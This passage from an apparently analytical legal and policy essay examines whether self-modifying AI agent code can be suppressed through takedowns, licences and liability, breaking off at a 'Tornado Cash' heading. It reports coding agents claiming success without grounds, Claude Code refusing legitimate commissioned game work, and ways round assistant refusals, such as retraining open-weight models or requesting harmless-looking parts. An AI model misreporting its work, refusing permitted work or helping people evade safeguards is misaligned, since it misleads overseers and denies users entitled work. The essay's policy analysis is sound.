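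PyPI has had longer to develop its procedures. It handled 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). Still, when attackers inserted password-stealing code into the popular package LiteLLM in 2026, users downloaded the infected versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined them. That took 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Thirteen people had reported the package, but a scaffold that works as advertised might not prompt any reports.

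### Pressure from officials

A government that couldn't lawfully ban agent code might ask platforms to remove it instead. The Supreme Court limited this tactic in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida, New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. According to the association, she also privately told insurers that she would go easier on unrelated violations if they stopped working with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade a company but can't use threats to make it suppress someone else's speech, and that Vullo had violated the First Amendment if the association's account was true.

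A Commerce Department official could therefore warn GitHub that criminals were using a particular scaffold, and ask the company to review it. The official couldn't legally threaten the export licences of its owner, Microsoft, if GitHub refused. In practice, GitHub may comply without a threat because the department has power over those licences.

The scaffold's author might never learn about the request and would struggle to prove that it caused the removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately linked the restrictions on their posts to that pressure.

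### Platform rules in place of a law

Platforms can act much faster than legislatures. GitHub finalized its exploit policy 36 days after the draft, and it could apply a new rule to users in every country at once. GitHub has already considered rules for other AI software. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) suggested treating deepfake tools much like exploits, by banning actively harmful projects and allowing dual-use ones.

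But a company can drop a rule as quickly as it adopts one, and it may have commercial reasons to do so. Microsoft, which signed the July letter against broad restrictions on open models, also sells AI coding tools. A ban on self-modifying agents would drive away some of the developers the company wants as customers.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether a platform applies its rules fairly. GitHub publishes the copyright notices it processes, but for the Exchange exploit it only emailed Jang and gave reporters a short statement. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes a difference in treatment that a court would expect a government to justify, but the First Amendment doesn't require a private company to explain it to users.

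One platform's decision to remove code doesn't bind other platforms. Jang's code remained available on GitLab after GitHub removed it, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021).

A more modest rule could build on the distinction GitHub and PyPI already draw between code for reading and code for installing. Registries could refuse packages that start a self-improving loop without isolating it, while GitHub left the source online for study. This would protect some people who install an agent without reading its code, but it wouldn't stop anyone who can follow a few lines of instructions. Python's standard installer can fetch a program directly from a GitHub repository, and OpenClaw's first users had to build it from source.

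## Whether removed code stays unavailable

When a platform deletes a repository, it removes only the copies on its own computers. People who downloaded the code earlier still have it, and another site may keep hosting it, as GitLab did with Jang's exploit. A programmer with a coding assistant may also be able to recreate the program without a copy. Removal still makes code harder to find and maintain, which may be enough to stop many casual users.

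### Clones and forks

Most open-source projects use Git, a program that records each change to a set of files. Git was designed to let programmers work without depending on a central server, so a copy downloaded with it, called a clone, normally contains the full history as well as the latest version. If a project is removed from GitHub, a single clone is enough to put the code and its history back online, though it lacks the discussions, bug reports and stars that GitHub adds.

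Git labels each commit with a hash, a short code calculated from the files, the description of the change and the hashes of earlier commits. If anyone alters an old file, the hash of every later commit changes. Someone who knows the original's latest hash can therefore check that a stranger's copy is complete and unaltered. A platform can use hashes to find exact copies, but a modified fork has different hashes from its first change onward, so somebody has to decide whether it is still the same program.

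Deleting the original repository does not delete its public forks. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, the oldest active public fork becomes the new parent, and pull requests from the other forks go there. If the maintainer makes the original private instead, the public forks split off and stay public. A maintainer who regrets publishing a scaffold therefore has little time to act before others fork it. For example, people forked autoresearch about 400 times a day at first.

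A copyright owner can have forks removed, but usually has to list them. GitHub used to disable every fork along with its parent, but stopped in 2014 because many forks differ from the parent in significant ways, as GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. GitHub may disable the whole network if the owner swears to have reviewed a representative number of the forks and to believe that all or most of them infringe. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that GitHub received 2,661 copyright notices in 2025, which affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

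Enforcing a law against self-modifying agent code would probably require a similar shortcut, because nobody could review OpenClaw's 87,800 forks one by one. The shortcut would also remove forks whose owners had taken out the self-modifying code.

### Archives and peer-to-peer hosting

Some organisations copy public code so that it outlasts its original host. The largest such archive is Software Heritage, a non-profit project launched in 2016 by Inria, the French national computing institute. It gathers repositories from GitHub, GitLab and many smaller hosts, and keeps them after the originals disappear. Researchers rely on it because the software behind an old paper often vanishes when a student leaves or a host closes. But Software Heritage has staff and an address, so a French court could order it to withdraw a project.

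Peer-to-peer systems have no central host to receive such an order. In Radicle, which builds on Git, volunteers choose which repositories to store on their computers, and the computers pass changes directly to one another. IPFS, a more general file-sharing system, finds a file by a hash of its contents instead of by the server that holds it. Any computer with the file can answer a request for that hash, even after the first publisher has gone offline.

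But a file on IPFS disappears once nobody chooses to keep it, and an obscure scaffold may have only one or two hosts. Volunteer hosts are also subject to the law where they live. Peer-to-peer hosting mainly helps people who already know what they are looking for, because far fewer programmers look for code on Radicle than on GitHub. A project that survives only on Radicle therefore loses most of its audience.

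### DeCSS and the printable pistol

DeCSS, the program in Corley's case, shows how copies can outlast a court order. European hackers released it in the autumn of 1999, and hundreds of websites soon posted it. *2600 Website Hit With Second Injunction* (Webster, 2000) reports that a California court order in January 2000 affected more than 500 sites worldwide. That August, a federal judge in New York ordered Corley's magazine to stop posting the program or linking to it. Almost four weeks later, copies were still plentiful, according to a *Salon* article extracted on Linux Today. Corley's site had replaced its links with a plain list of more than 200 addresses.

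The number of copies later fell slowly. An English-language search on AltaVista, then a leading search engine, found 28 sites posting the program in January 2001 and 23 in March 2003. Only seven sites kept it up for the whole 26 months, so most of the sites in the second count had either posted it later or been missed by the first search. AltaVista changed its methods during the period, and the first count came after the New York ruling, so these figures can't show how many sites removed the program because of the ruling.

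By 2003 people who wanted to copy DVDs had better programs than DeCSS. Many of the sites still hosting it seem to have kept it up as a protest against the law, and a growing number posted it in forms that a computer couldn't run directly, such as a picture of the code. An attempt to suppress agent code might produce the same reaction, since many programmers already regard publishing code as a matter of free speech.

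The copies also weakened the legal case for the California order, which rested on the claim that DeCSS revealed a trade secret. In 2004 a state appeals court reversed the order, partly because the program had spread so widely that the information was probably no longer secret. A judge asked to block a scaffold that thousands of people already have might similarly doubt that an order would achieve anything.

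Defense Distributed released the plans for its 3D-printed Liberator pistol in early May 2013, and 100,000 people downloaded them in two days, according to the Victoria and Albert Museum in London. On 9 May the company took them down at the State Department's request, WRVO's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013) reported that day. Cody Wilson, the company's founder, said it would clear its own servers, but that removing the plans from public access altogether "might be an impossible standard", according to Smithsonian Magazine. By then the files were also on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

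Making a Liberator gun from the downloaded files took a 3D printer, the right plastic and some skill, and most of the 100,000 people who downloaded them probably never tried. Agent code has fewer such obstacles. Anyone who can download a scaffold already has a computer, and may need only an account with a model supplier to run it.

### What friction can achieve

Supporters of restriction can accept all this and still favour removal, because a law can reduce harm without eliminating every copy. Once GitHub takes a project down, links in tutorials stop working, the project disappears from GitHub's search results, and newcomers lose the reassurance of its star count. Someone who finds a copy elsewhere has to wonder whether a criminal has added something to it, a realistic worry given the password thieves on ClawHub. Hashes help only people who know the right one and how to check it.

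Removal also cuts users off from updates, which matters more for some projects than others. OpenClaw depends on maintainers to fix security flaws, and any scaffold that uses a hosted model may stop working when the provider changes its API. Autoresearch needs much less upkeep. OSSInsight considers Autoresearch's core finished and describes the forks as islands whose owners keep their findings private. Removing the original in late March would have had little effect on those users. Cutting off updates is therefore least effective against small, finished programs, and a self-improving loop can be very small.

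Casual users are the easiest to deter. Many of OpenClaw's contributors aren't professional developers, and they may give up if the usual installation command fails. How much deterring them helps depends on the harm. Suppose 10,000 people would run a risky loop without isolating it, and removal deters 9,000 of them. If every run has the same small chance of damaging somebody's server, the expected number of accidents falls by 90%, which is a very good result for a measure that takes little effort. But if the main fear is a criminal gang, or a single system that nobody can stop, the other 1,000 people matter most. They are also the most determined, and without updates they would be running older software with known flaws.

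The 90% is an invented figure, and the real one is hard to estimate. The DeCSS counts covered sites that posted the program, not people who used it, and the Liberator's downloads came before the removal. A government could get better evidence by comparing how many people install a package before and after a registry removes it for an ordinary reason, such as a trademark dispute, though this would miss people who switched to a similar program.

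### The Claude Code leak

In spring 2026, Anthropic tried to remove leaked source code for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code is a scaffold that connects Anthropic's models to a programmer's files and tools. On 31 March, a routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the agent's full source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The archive held nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines. The security company Trend Micro traces the mistake to a settings file that failed to exclude debugging files from the package. The researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the archive, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub.

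Fortune (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source by mistake in February 2025, and that Anthropic took that code down.

The 2026 leak contained no model weights, but it showed how the agent assembles the information it gives the model and turns a request into a series of actions. It also included unreleased features. One of them, a mild form of self-modification, would let Claude review its latest session for possible improvements and carry the lessons into later conversations.

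After Anthropic sent copyright notices, GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate forks of a repository that Anthropic had made public. Within hours the company narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others, almost 99% of the total. A law that relies on removing whole networks of forks risks similar mistakes, especially since officials would know the code less well than Anthropic knew its own.

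The takedown probably reduced the number of exact copies that people could easily find on GitHub, but it may not have reached other copies. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a personal blog post, reports more than 41,500 forks, as well as copies on decentralised platforms that ignore takedown notices. The post is weak evidence for the fork count, which is far higher than the number of repositories GitHub disabled.

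The more important response was a rewrite by a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, who used OpenAI's Codex overnight to rebuild the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python, and published the result as Claw-Code. The aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. Claw-Code reached 100,000 stars faster than any earlier GitHub project. It was still online at the end of April, when Jenkins wrote about it, and Heise's *Claude Code Leak* also describes it as surviving the takedowns.

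#### Copyright and a ban on function

Whether Claw-Code infringes Anthropic's copyright is unsettled. Programmers have long used a "clean room" to reproduce what a program does without copying its code. One team studies the original and describes its behaviour, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the description. Jenkins notes that courts have yet to apply this idea to AI. If one model both reads the old code and writes the new code, it is unclear what would count as the second team.

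Anthropic may also have trouble proving that it owns a copyright in Claude Code. It reportedly used Claude Code to write about 90% of the product's code, and US copyright law doesn't protect work created entirely by AI. The company would have to show that its programmers made enough creative choices themselves.

Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so a truly independent rewrite of removed code does not infringe it. A ban that defined self-modifying agent code by its function would cover the rewrite as fully as the original. The copy-protection law that Corley broke defined what it banned in this way.

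Rewritten versions of removed code would be hard to find. A platform can search for files that match a known program, but a version in another language may share hardly a line with it. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point about DeCSS with an online gallery of different programs that all decrypt DVDs. An old Dartmouth wiki, the DOSC TWiki, describes the gallery. His contributors had to write their versions by hand, but one person with a coding assistant can produce a new version in an evening. Someone would have to decide whether the ban covered each one.

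### Rebuilding from a description

Jin had the leaked source to work from and rebuilt only the core. Claw-Code's popularity doesn't show that it works as well as Claude Code. After a successful ban, a programmer might have no source, only a description of what the removed program did.

A few paragraphs of description are probably enough to recreate the simplest programs, such as the first BabyAGI or autoresearch. Such descriptions would remain available after a ban on publishing the code, because a ban that also covered essays and research papers would be very unlikely to survive constitutional review.

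Larger programs are much harder to rebuild. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether AI agents could write a new program that behaved the same way as an existing one, given the working program and its documentation but not its source code. The 200 programs ranged from small command-line tools to SQLite, a widely used database. None of the nine models fully reproduced any of them. The best model passed at least 95% of the tests for only six programs (3%). Developers have released considerably stronger models since.

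A November test, *SWE-Recreation* (Xu and Yu, 2026), gave agents even less to work with. The agents used 54 real websites and Android apps through the screen, as a person would, and had to build replicas that met 1,446 requirements they couldn't see. The best of five leading systems fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements, averaged across the applications. Some failures came from missing a feature while exploring and others from building it badly. A written description would help with the first problem but not the second.

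Agents do better with a precise specification. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could revive software that no longer ran and rebuild industrial programs from open specifications. Two models met the pass criteria on all thirteen tasks in one set, though the test of a fluid-flow program couldn't show whether the program solved the equations. The team also found 28 faults in its automatic checks, 24 of which had rejected acceptable work. Low scores on other tests may therefore partly reflect bad checks.

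*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test because it asks coding agents to build other agents. In one part, the coding agents must build a complete agent from a plain-language requirement. None of the systems came close to doing this. Some of the agents they built worked only on examples already seen. Others looked complete, but almost nothing in them worked. The coding agents also sometimes reported success without grounds.

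These results make removal look more useful than the Claw-Code story suggests, at least against beginners. A hobbyist who can't read code might ask for a self-improving agent and get one that looks convincing but doesn't work, whereas thousands of users have already shown that a published scaffold runs. An experienced programmer could spot the fake parts and ask for repairs. The programmer could also easily check progress with the test that a self-improving loop has to include, though the test could mislead if the agent only learned to pass the visible examples.

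A highly tuned scaffold is harder to replace than the loop that produced it. Someone who rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop would still have to pay for a new two-week search to produce a tuned scaffold. A coding assistant could add the main features described in the paper without that search, but it is unknown how much of the improvement those features would recover, because the winning agent also accumulated many smaller changes.

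### Refusals by coding assistants

If people rely on AI models to rewrite removed code, the models' suppliers can make rewriting harder. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) says that users began reporting in late October 2026 that Claude Code refused to recreate existing games. Anthropic had not announced any change when the article appeared on 1 November. One user, who owns a company that makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games, complained that a blanket rule against games "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work". Anthropic's support bot reportedly replied that the policy had no exceptions.

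The rule didn't work consistently either. The owner said Claude Code kept doing the work after the instruction reportedly arrived, and began refusing only when asked whether the rule applied. Other developers reported that separate cybersecurity safeguards had blocked work on anti-cheating software and a security review of a developer's own game.

A supplier that refused to write self-modifying scaffolds would face a worse version of the same problem. Companies now use coding agents to build other agents, and much of that work looks like the early stages of a self-improving loop. A person who asks once to "test this agent and fix whatever fails" is doing ordinary maintenance, but a program that repeats the request all night is running a self-improving loop. The supplier would therefore miss many loops if it refused only a narrow set of requests, and would lose customers to a competitor if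 it refused a broad one.

Refusals would still slow down people who rent their models. They would do little to stop people who use open-weight models, since those users can retrain the models to ignore the safeguards. A programmer could also ask a rented model for harmless-looking parts of a scaffold and assemble them by hand. This takes some skill, but most programmers already work this way.

### Weights and datasets

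Rewriting is a much smaller threat to a restriction on model weights than to one on code. A paper can describe a model's design in full without giving readers the weights, which come only from training. Repeating Qwen's training would probably take a single H100 at least 15 years. Training on different data would produce a different model, though perhaps one with similar abilities.

Weights are also harder to host. Autoresearch's 630 lines of code take up perhaps 25 kilobytes, while Qwen's weights take up about 70 gigabytes, nearly three million times as much. If 1,000 people download the model from one site, the host must send 70 terabytes. File-sharing networks reduce this load by having downloaders send pieces to each other.

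The size of a popular model's weights doesn't stop people from copying them. In March 2023 somebody posted a file-sharing link to the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies stayed in circulation. The best time to secure or destroy weights is therefore before anyone outside the company has them. Without the weights, outsiders can't simply rebuild the model, as they could a small scaffold.

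Someone with access to a model may be able to imitate it by collecting its answers to many questions and training another model on them, which engineers call distillation. This takes much less computing than training from scratch, but it requires a reasonably capable model to start with. Once the supplier closes the service, only people who have already saved the answers can use this method.

Large datasets can be just as hard to replace. A description may list all of a dataset's source websites, but pages change and disappear, and their owners may since have blocked automatic collection. Self-improving loops produce valuable data too. The archive of agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine run is mostly text that anyone could copy quickly, but a person who lost it would have to pay for a new search and would probably get different agents.

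## Licences that forbid certain uses

An author can't recall copies of a program but can attach terms to them. Copying, changing or sharing someone else's code normally requires the owner's permission, and the owner can limit that permission, so a licence can forbid uses that the law allows. An author who fears unsupervised self-improvement could therefore forbid it without waiting for Congress to legislate, and the First Amendment doesn't prevent a private author from setting such terms.

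### Kinds of use-restricted licence

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let an author share an AI system while forbidding listed uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) presented them as a way for developers to set enforceable rules alongside legislation. One version, OpenRAIL, allows commercial use and free sharing but keeps the list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passes on the system or a changed version must impose the same bans on the next user. Systems released under these licences include the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

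These licences can cover code as well as models. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, studied 308 licences made with an online generator. The generator inserts ten compulsory bans, including one on creating malware, and offers 15 optional ones. Nearly half of the licences covered source code, though people chose fewer optional bans for code than for anything else the licences covered.

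Some companies write their own licences for open-weight models and attach a use policy. Google's terms for its Gemma models, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), require anyone who shares Gemma or a model derived from it to include a copy of the agreement. The terms also forbid uses such as generating pornography. But users can easily find a capable model without such terms. McDuff and colleagues list Qwen, the model family in the Mendel Gödel Machine experiment, among those with ordinary open-source licences.

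Ethical-source licences apply the same idea to software in general. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke introduced the best known, the Hippocratic Licence, in 2019. It forbids using the software to violate human rights, which early versions defined by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This ban would rarely affect a hobbyist's self-improving loop, which may be dangerous even if it violates no one's rights while it runs.

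### What the agent projects use

Of the four best-known agent projects, only AutoGPT restricts use, and its restriction concerns competition, not safety. According to the project's documentation, most of the repository is under the MIT licence, but the folder containing its newer platform is under the Polyform Shield licence. EliteContentMarketer's *AutoGPT*, an entry in a software directory, describes that licence as letting people read the source but not use it to compete with the owner, a rule that does not stop users from running the platform unsupervised.

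BabyAGI and OpenClaw use the MIT licence, which does not forbid particular uses, but autoresearch's licence is slightly less clear. SourcePulse's *autoresearch by karpathy* lists it as MIT, but an automated check by RepoPilot in June 2026 found no licence file in the repository. Both can be right if the project names the licence without including its text. That would probably be enough to give users permission, though a cautious company might want the full text.

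A project that changes its licence can't easily take back what it has already released. After AutoGPT adopted its new terms, Textualization's *AutoGPT-Classic* appeared as a fork of the older code. Its README calls the new licence "proprietary" and warns that the fork receives no security updates. If OpenClaw adopted a licence that banned unsupervised self-improvement, people could keep using and developing the last MIT-licensed version.

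### Why open source rejects these limits

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that restrict fields of use. Clause 6 of its definition, *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), gives business and genetic research as examples of fields that a licence may not exclude. According to the annotation, the clause is mainly meant to keep commercial users in the community. Clause 5 forbids discrimination against people or groups. Under its annotation, a licence may include a reminder to obey export restrictions, but may not make those restrictions part of its terms.

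The Open Source Initiative would probably reject a licence that bans unsupervised loops, even if its author argued that the ban limits how people run a program, not the field in which they use it. Research on self-improving agents is a field, and many of its experiments run unattended. The ban would also conflict with the free-software movement's first principle, that people may run a program for any purpose.

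This strictness has a practical reason. Programmers routinely combine hundreds of packages, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, anyone using the result would have to check every list first. The lists might also depend on contested words such as "harm", or on "self-improvement", which is hard to define even in a statute.

A project that adopts a use restriction can no longer accurately call itself open source. Major Linux distributions such as Debian won't include it in their main collections, and some companies will forbid their programmers to use it. It also can't include code under the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who shares a combined program to do so without added restrictions. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines open-source software partly by the right to use it freely, so a foundation that adopted a use ban might no longer qualify for the lighter duties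 the Act gives open-source stewards.

Adding a ban on certain uses to the README of MIT-licensed code probably wouldn't work, because the MIT licence gives permission "without restriction". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds the same conflict in models released under the Apache 2.0 licence with a separate use policy. Apache's broad permissions are incompatible with the policy's limits, and users don't have to accept the licence.

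### Enforcing a licence in court

Robert Jacobsen led a project that gave away software for controlling model railways. A rival, Matthew Katzer, used some of its files in a commercial product without the credits and notices that the licence required. Katzer argued that this was at most a breach of contract, not copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

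A condition limits the permission a licence gives, whereas a covenant is only a promise. Someone who breaks a condition has no permission to copy and may be infringing copyright. The railway licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met certain terms, and courts generally read this phrase as creating a condition (Campbell, 2008). The court also recognised that authors who charge nothing still have interests to protect, such as getting credit and attracting collaborators (Stanford CIS, 2008).

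Jacobsen still had to wait for a remedy after winning the ruling, which left many issues open (Law Journal Newsletters, 2009). In January 2009 the trial judge refused him a preliminary injunction because he had not shown specific harm. Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 in a settlement the following year.

A ban on certain uses is harder to enforce than the terms in Jacobsen's licence, which governed copying and changing the files. In MDY Industries v. Blizzard (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players who used a bot to play World of Warcraft for them, against the game's terms, had broken a contract but had not infringed copyright, because running the bot neither copied nor adapted the game. Under the ruling, breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work.

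A clause against self-modification has a better chance of holding up under this rule, because a self-modifying agent copies and adapts its scaffold in every round. The user could reply that American copyright law lets the owner of a copy make adaptations that are essential to using the program. Courts would have to decide whether someone who downloads a free scaffold owns the copy, and whether letting the program rewrite itself is essential to using it.

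#### Who may sue, and for how much

Only the copyright owner, or someone to whom the owner has given exclusive rights, can sue for infringement, so neither a regulator nor a stranger whose server the agent has damaged can enforce the licence. Ownership may be divided, because each contributor normally owns the code they wrote. The AutoGPT project asks people who change its platform folder to accept a *Contributor License Agreement*, which sets the terms on which the British company Determinist may use their code. Without such an agreement, a project's maintainer may be able to sue over only part of the program.

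Owners prefer copyright claims to contract claims, according to EFF, because copyright damages are often larger, the rules on injunctions differ, and the winner can ask for legal fees. For wilful infringement, a court can award up to $150,000 per work, according to WBHM's *In a first-of-its-kind decision, an AI company wins a copyright infringement lawsuit*. But American authors must generally register their copyright before suing, and they can usually get this kind of award only if they registered before the infringement began. Otherwise they must show real losses or the infringer's profits, and a hobbyist who runs the code overnight causes no losses and makes no profit.

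A copyright licence also does not bind someone who independently rewrites the program. In March 2026, Dan Blanchard, who maintains the Python package chardet, released a rewritten version under the MIT licence. Earlier versions had used the stricter LGPL, and *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes the dispute over whether rewriting code with a language model is a legitimate way to remove its licence terms. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for applying that licence to the new version because nobody had identified any protected text from the old one (quoted in Willison, 2026).

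### Whether AI-written code has an owner

A copyright licence cannot restrict the use of code that has no copyright owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that American copyright law requires a human author. Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Chauvet and Fisher, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2026).

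Thaler argued that he was the author because he built and used the system, but the court did not decide this point because he raised it too late. Kühn (2026), in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear LLM-Backed AI Case Regarding Copyright*, argues that the case does little harm to free software. It concerned an image that no person had edited, whereas programmers usually ask an AI agent to change an existing program and then rework the result themselves. Kühn may have an interest in this conclusion, as an employee of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends licences that depend on copyright, but the court also said that people can own work they make with AI's help.

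It is unclear how much AI help a work can involve before copyright no longer protects it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. People can still own the parts they wrote themselves, and the office decides each case on its facts. According to McBrayer, Jason Allen is challenging that approach after the office refused to register an image he had made with more than 600 prompts. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) reported that the case was still pending in late May 2026.

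If Codex wrote most of the agent OpenClaw, as Steinberger says, his copyright might cover only his own edits and the way he selected and arranged the rest. A developer's employment contract may also have already given the code to the employer, as O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* notes.

Self-modification weakens the copyright claim further. A person may have written the original scaffold, but each round can replace some of it with text that a model wrote and no person chose. After enough rounds, the program may contain hardly anything the original author owns. A licence that forbids self-modification would then gradually cease to cover the program as it modified itself.

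A contract can restrict a user even if nobody owns the code, but the user has to agree to it. Hugging Face can make people accept terms before they download a model, while anyone can download a public GitHub repository without agreeing to the author's terms. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't restrict someone who gets a copy from one of them.

### Adoption and compliance

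Use-restricted licences are common for models. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. The team's 2025 study looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1% had behavioural restrictions and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that, measured by downloads, licences with use policies have been replacing unrestricted ones.

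The restrictions often disappear as people build on the models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models to about 136,000 GitHub repositories that use them. Applications built on models with use-restricted licences kept that type of licence only 0.4% of the time. Across all licence types, the application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of the links from model to application.

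These figures probably overstate how many developers broke a licence. Jewitt and colleagues looked for Python code that calls a model by name, and an application containing such code may not include the model. Its user may instead download the weights from Hugging Face, with the original licence attached. The figures are better evidence that someone who reads only the application's licence won't learn of the model's restrictions.

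Developers often neglect even simple licence duties. The MIT licence and similar ones require people to include the licence text, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the full text with only 4.2% of the models labelled as having such a licence. The figure for applications was 91.9%, so scaffold developers may comply more often than model publishers. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) examined 232,270 chains of datasets, models and applications, and found that in 39% of them a product with a definite licence was built on a component with an unknown one. The paper recommends that owners who need compliance use contracts or controlled access as well as a licence.

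Much less is known about whether users obey the bans. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking this as "severely lacking". A scanner can find restricted code in a public repository, but it can't detect how someone uses that code privately.

### A clause against unsupervised self-improvement

Suppose the author of a self-modifying scaffold replaces its MIT licence with one containing this clause:

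> You may copy, change and share this program, provided that you do not let an AI system repeatedly rewrite it, test it and keep the better version while it is connected to the internet, unless a person approves each new version before it runs. You must give these terms to anyone who receives a copy or a changed version from you.

The words "provided that" make the ban a condition of the licence, and the ban concerns rewriting, which copyright covers. The ban allows research on a disconnected machine, but a licence containing it would still not qualify as open source.

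A hobbyist could download the scaffold without opening the licence file, connect it to an open-weight model and leave it running overnight with full internet access, and the author would have no way of knowing. If the hobbyist posted the results online the next day, the author could ask them to stop, and GitHub might remove a public fork after a copyright complaint, but the copy at home would keep running.

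The author could sue, but would first have to register the copyright and separate the human-written parts from the AI-written ones. The hobbyist would argue that the law allows people to adapt their own copies. Even if the author won, the award might be less than the legal fees, and the hobbyist could switch to an older version under the MIT licence or have a coding assistant write a replacement.

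The clause would have more effect on a company whose lawyers check licences before its programmers install anything. Such a company would probably obey the clause or choose another scaffold, but it is also more likely than the hobbyist to have already isolated the agent.

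## Liability of maintainers for harm done with their code

A maintainer may have to pay for the damage an agent does even if they can't control how people use it. If maintainers had good reason to fear lawsuits or prosecution, some would stop publishing self-modifying agent code even without a ban. At present, an unpaid American maintainer faces fairly little legal risk unless they also run the software for others or promote it for harmful ends.

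Liability would also deter people unevenly, because a programmer with a house and a well-known name has more to lose than an anonymous one with no savings.

### Negligence and the unpaid maintainer

If a user's agent damages a stranger's computer and the stranger sues the maintainer for negligence, the stranger has to prove that the maintainer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss.

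American courts generally expect people to take ordinary care when their actions create a risk of injury or property damage, even if they are unpaid. Courts are much less willing to compensate purely financial losses, such as a day's sales, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. A maintainer could also argue that posting code creates no risk until someone runs it. It is hard to predict whether this argument would succeed, because no American court seems to have held an unpaid open-source maintainer liable for harm that a user's copy caused a stranger.

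Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for breach in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A person is careless if they skip a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a maintainer could spend two hours, worth $100, locking the file that lists an agent's limits. If there is a 2% chance that some user's unlocked copy will cause a loss of $8,000, the expected loss is $160, so the maintainer should lock the file. In a popular project, P is higher because more copies are running, while B stays the same. Courts rarely calculate this with real figures, but the test shows why a maintainer's failure to add a cheap, obvious safeguard would be an injured stranger's best argument.

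Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. The user chose the model, gave the agent its passwords and started the run. A court may decide that someone else's later act breaks the link between the maintainer and the damage, especially if that act was a crime the maintainer couldn't have foreseen. Ordinary carelessness is less likely to break the link because it is easier to foresee. A README that tells users to keep the agent offline helps the maintainer show care, but it is also proof that the maintainer foresaw the danger. The agent's own edits probably wouldn't break the link, since an agent isn't a legal person and the maintainer designed it to edit itself.

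### Free code as a product

Strict product liability is easier to prove than negligence because the injured person has to show that a product was defective, not that its maker was careless. But American courts traditionally apply it only to people in the business of selling or distributing products. A hobbyist who posts code isn't in that business, though a company that gives away an agent to attract customers might be.

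Courts have also not settled when software counts as a product. Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991) was a product liability lawsuit over the mushroom book that came up in the gun-file case. Two people who relied on the book when picking wild mushrooms needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's ideas as a product, but suggested in passing that software might be one if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A scaffold is both a working tool and a text that explains a method, so a court could follow either line of reasoning.

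### "As is" and people who never saw the licence

The MIT licence provides software "as is", without any warranty, and states that the authors are not liable for claims arising from it. These terms may stop a user from suing, though courts sometimes refuse to enforce them when the author was grossly negligent or someone was injured.

The licence's disclaimer doesn't bind a stranger whose server the agent damages, because the stranger never accepted it. It is also a poor warning to users, since the same paragraph accompanies very many harmless programs. A maintainer would get more protection from a sentence at the top of the README that says the agent can edit its own limits and explains how to prevent this.

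### Tornado Cash

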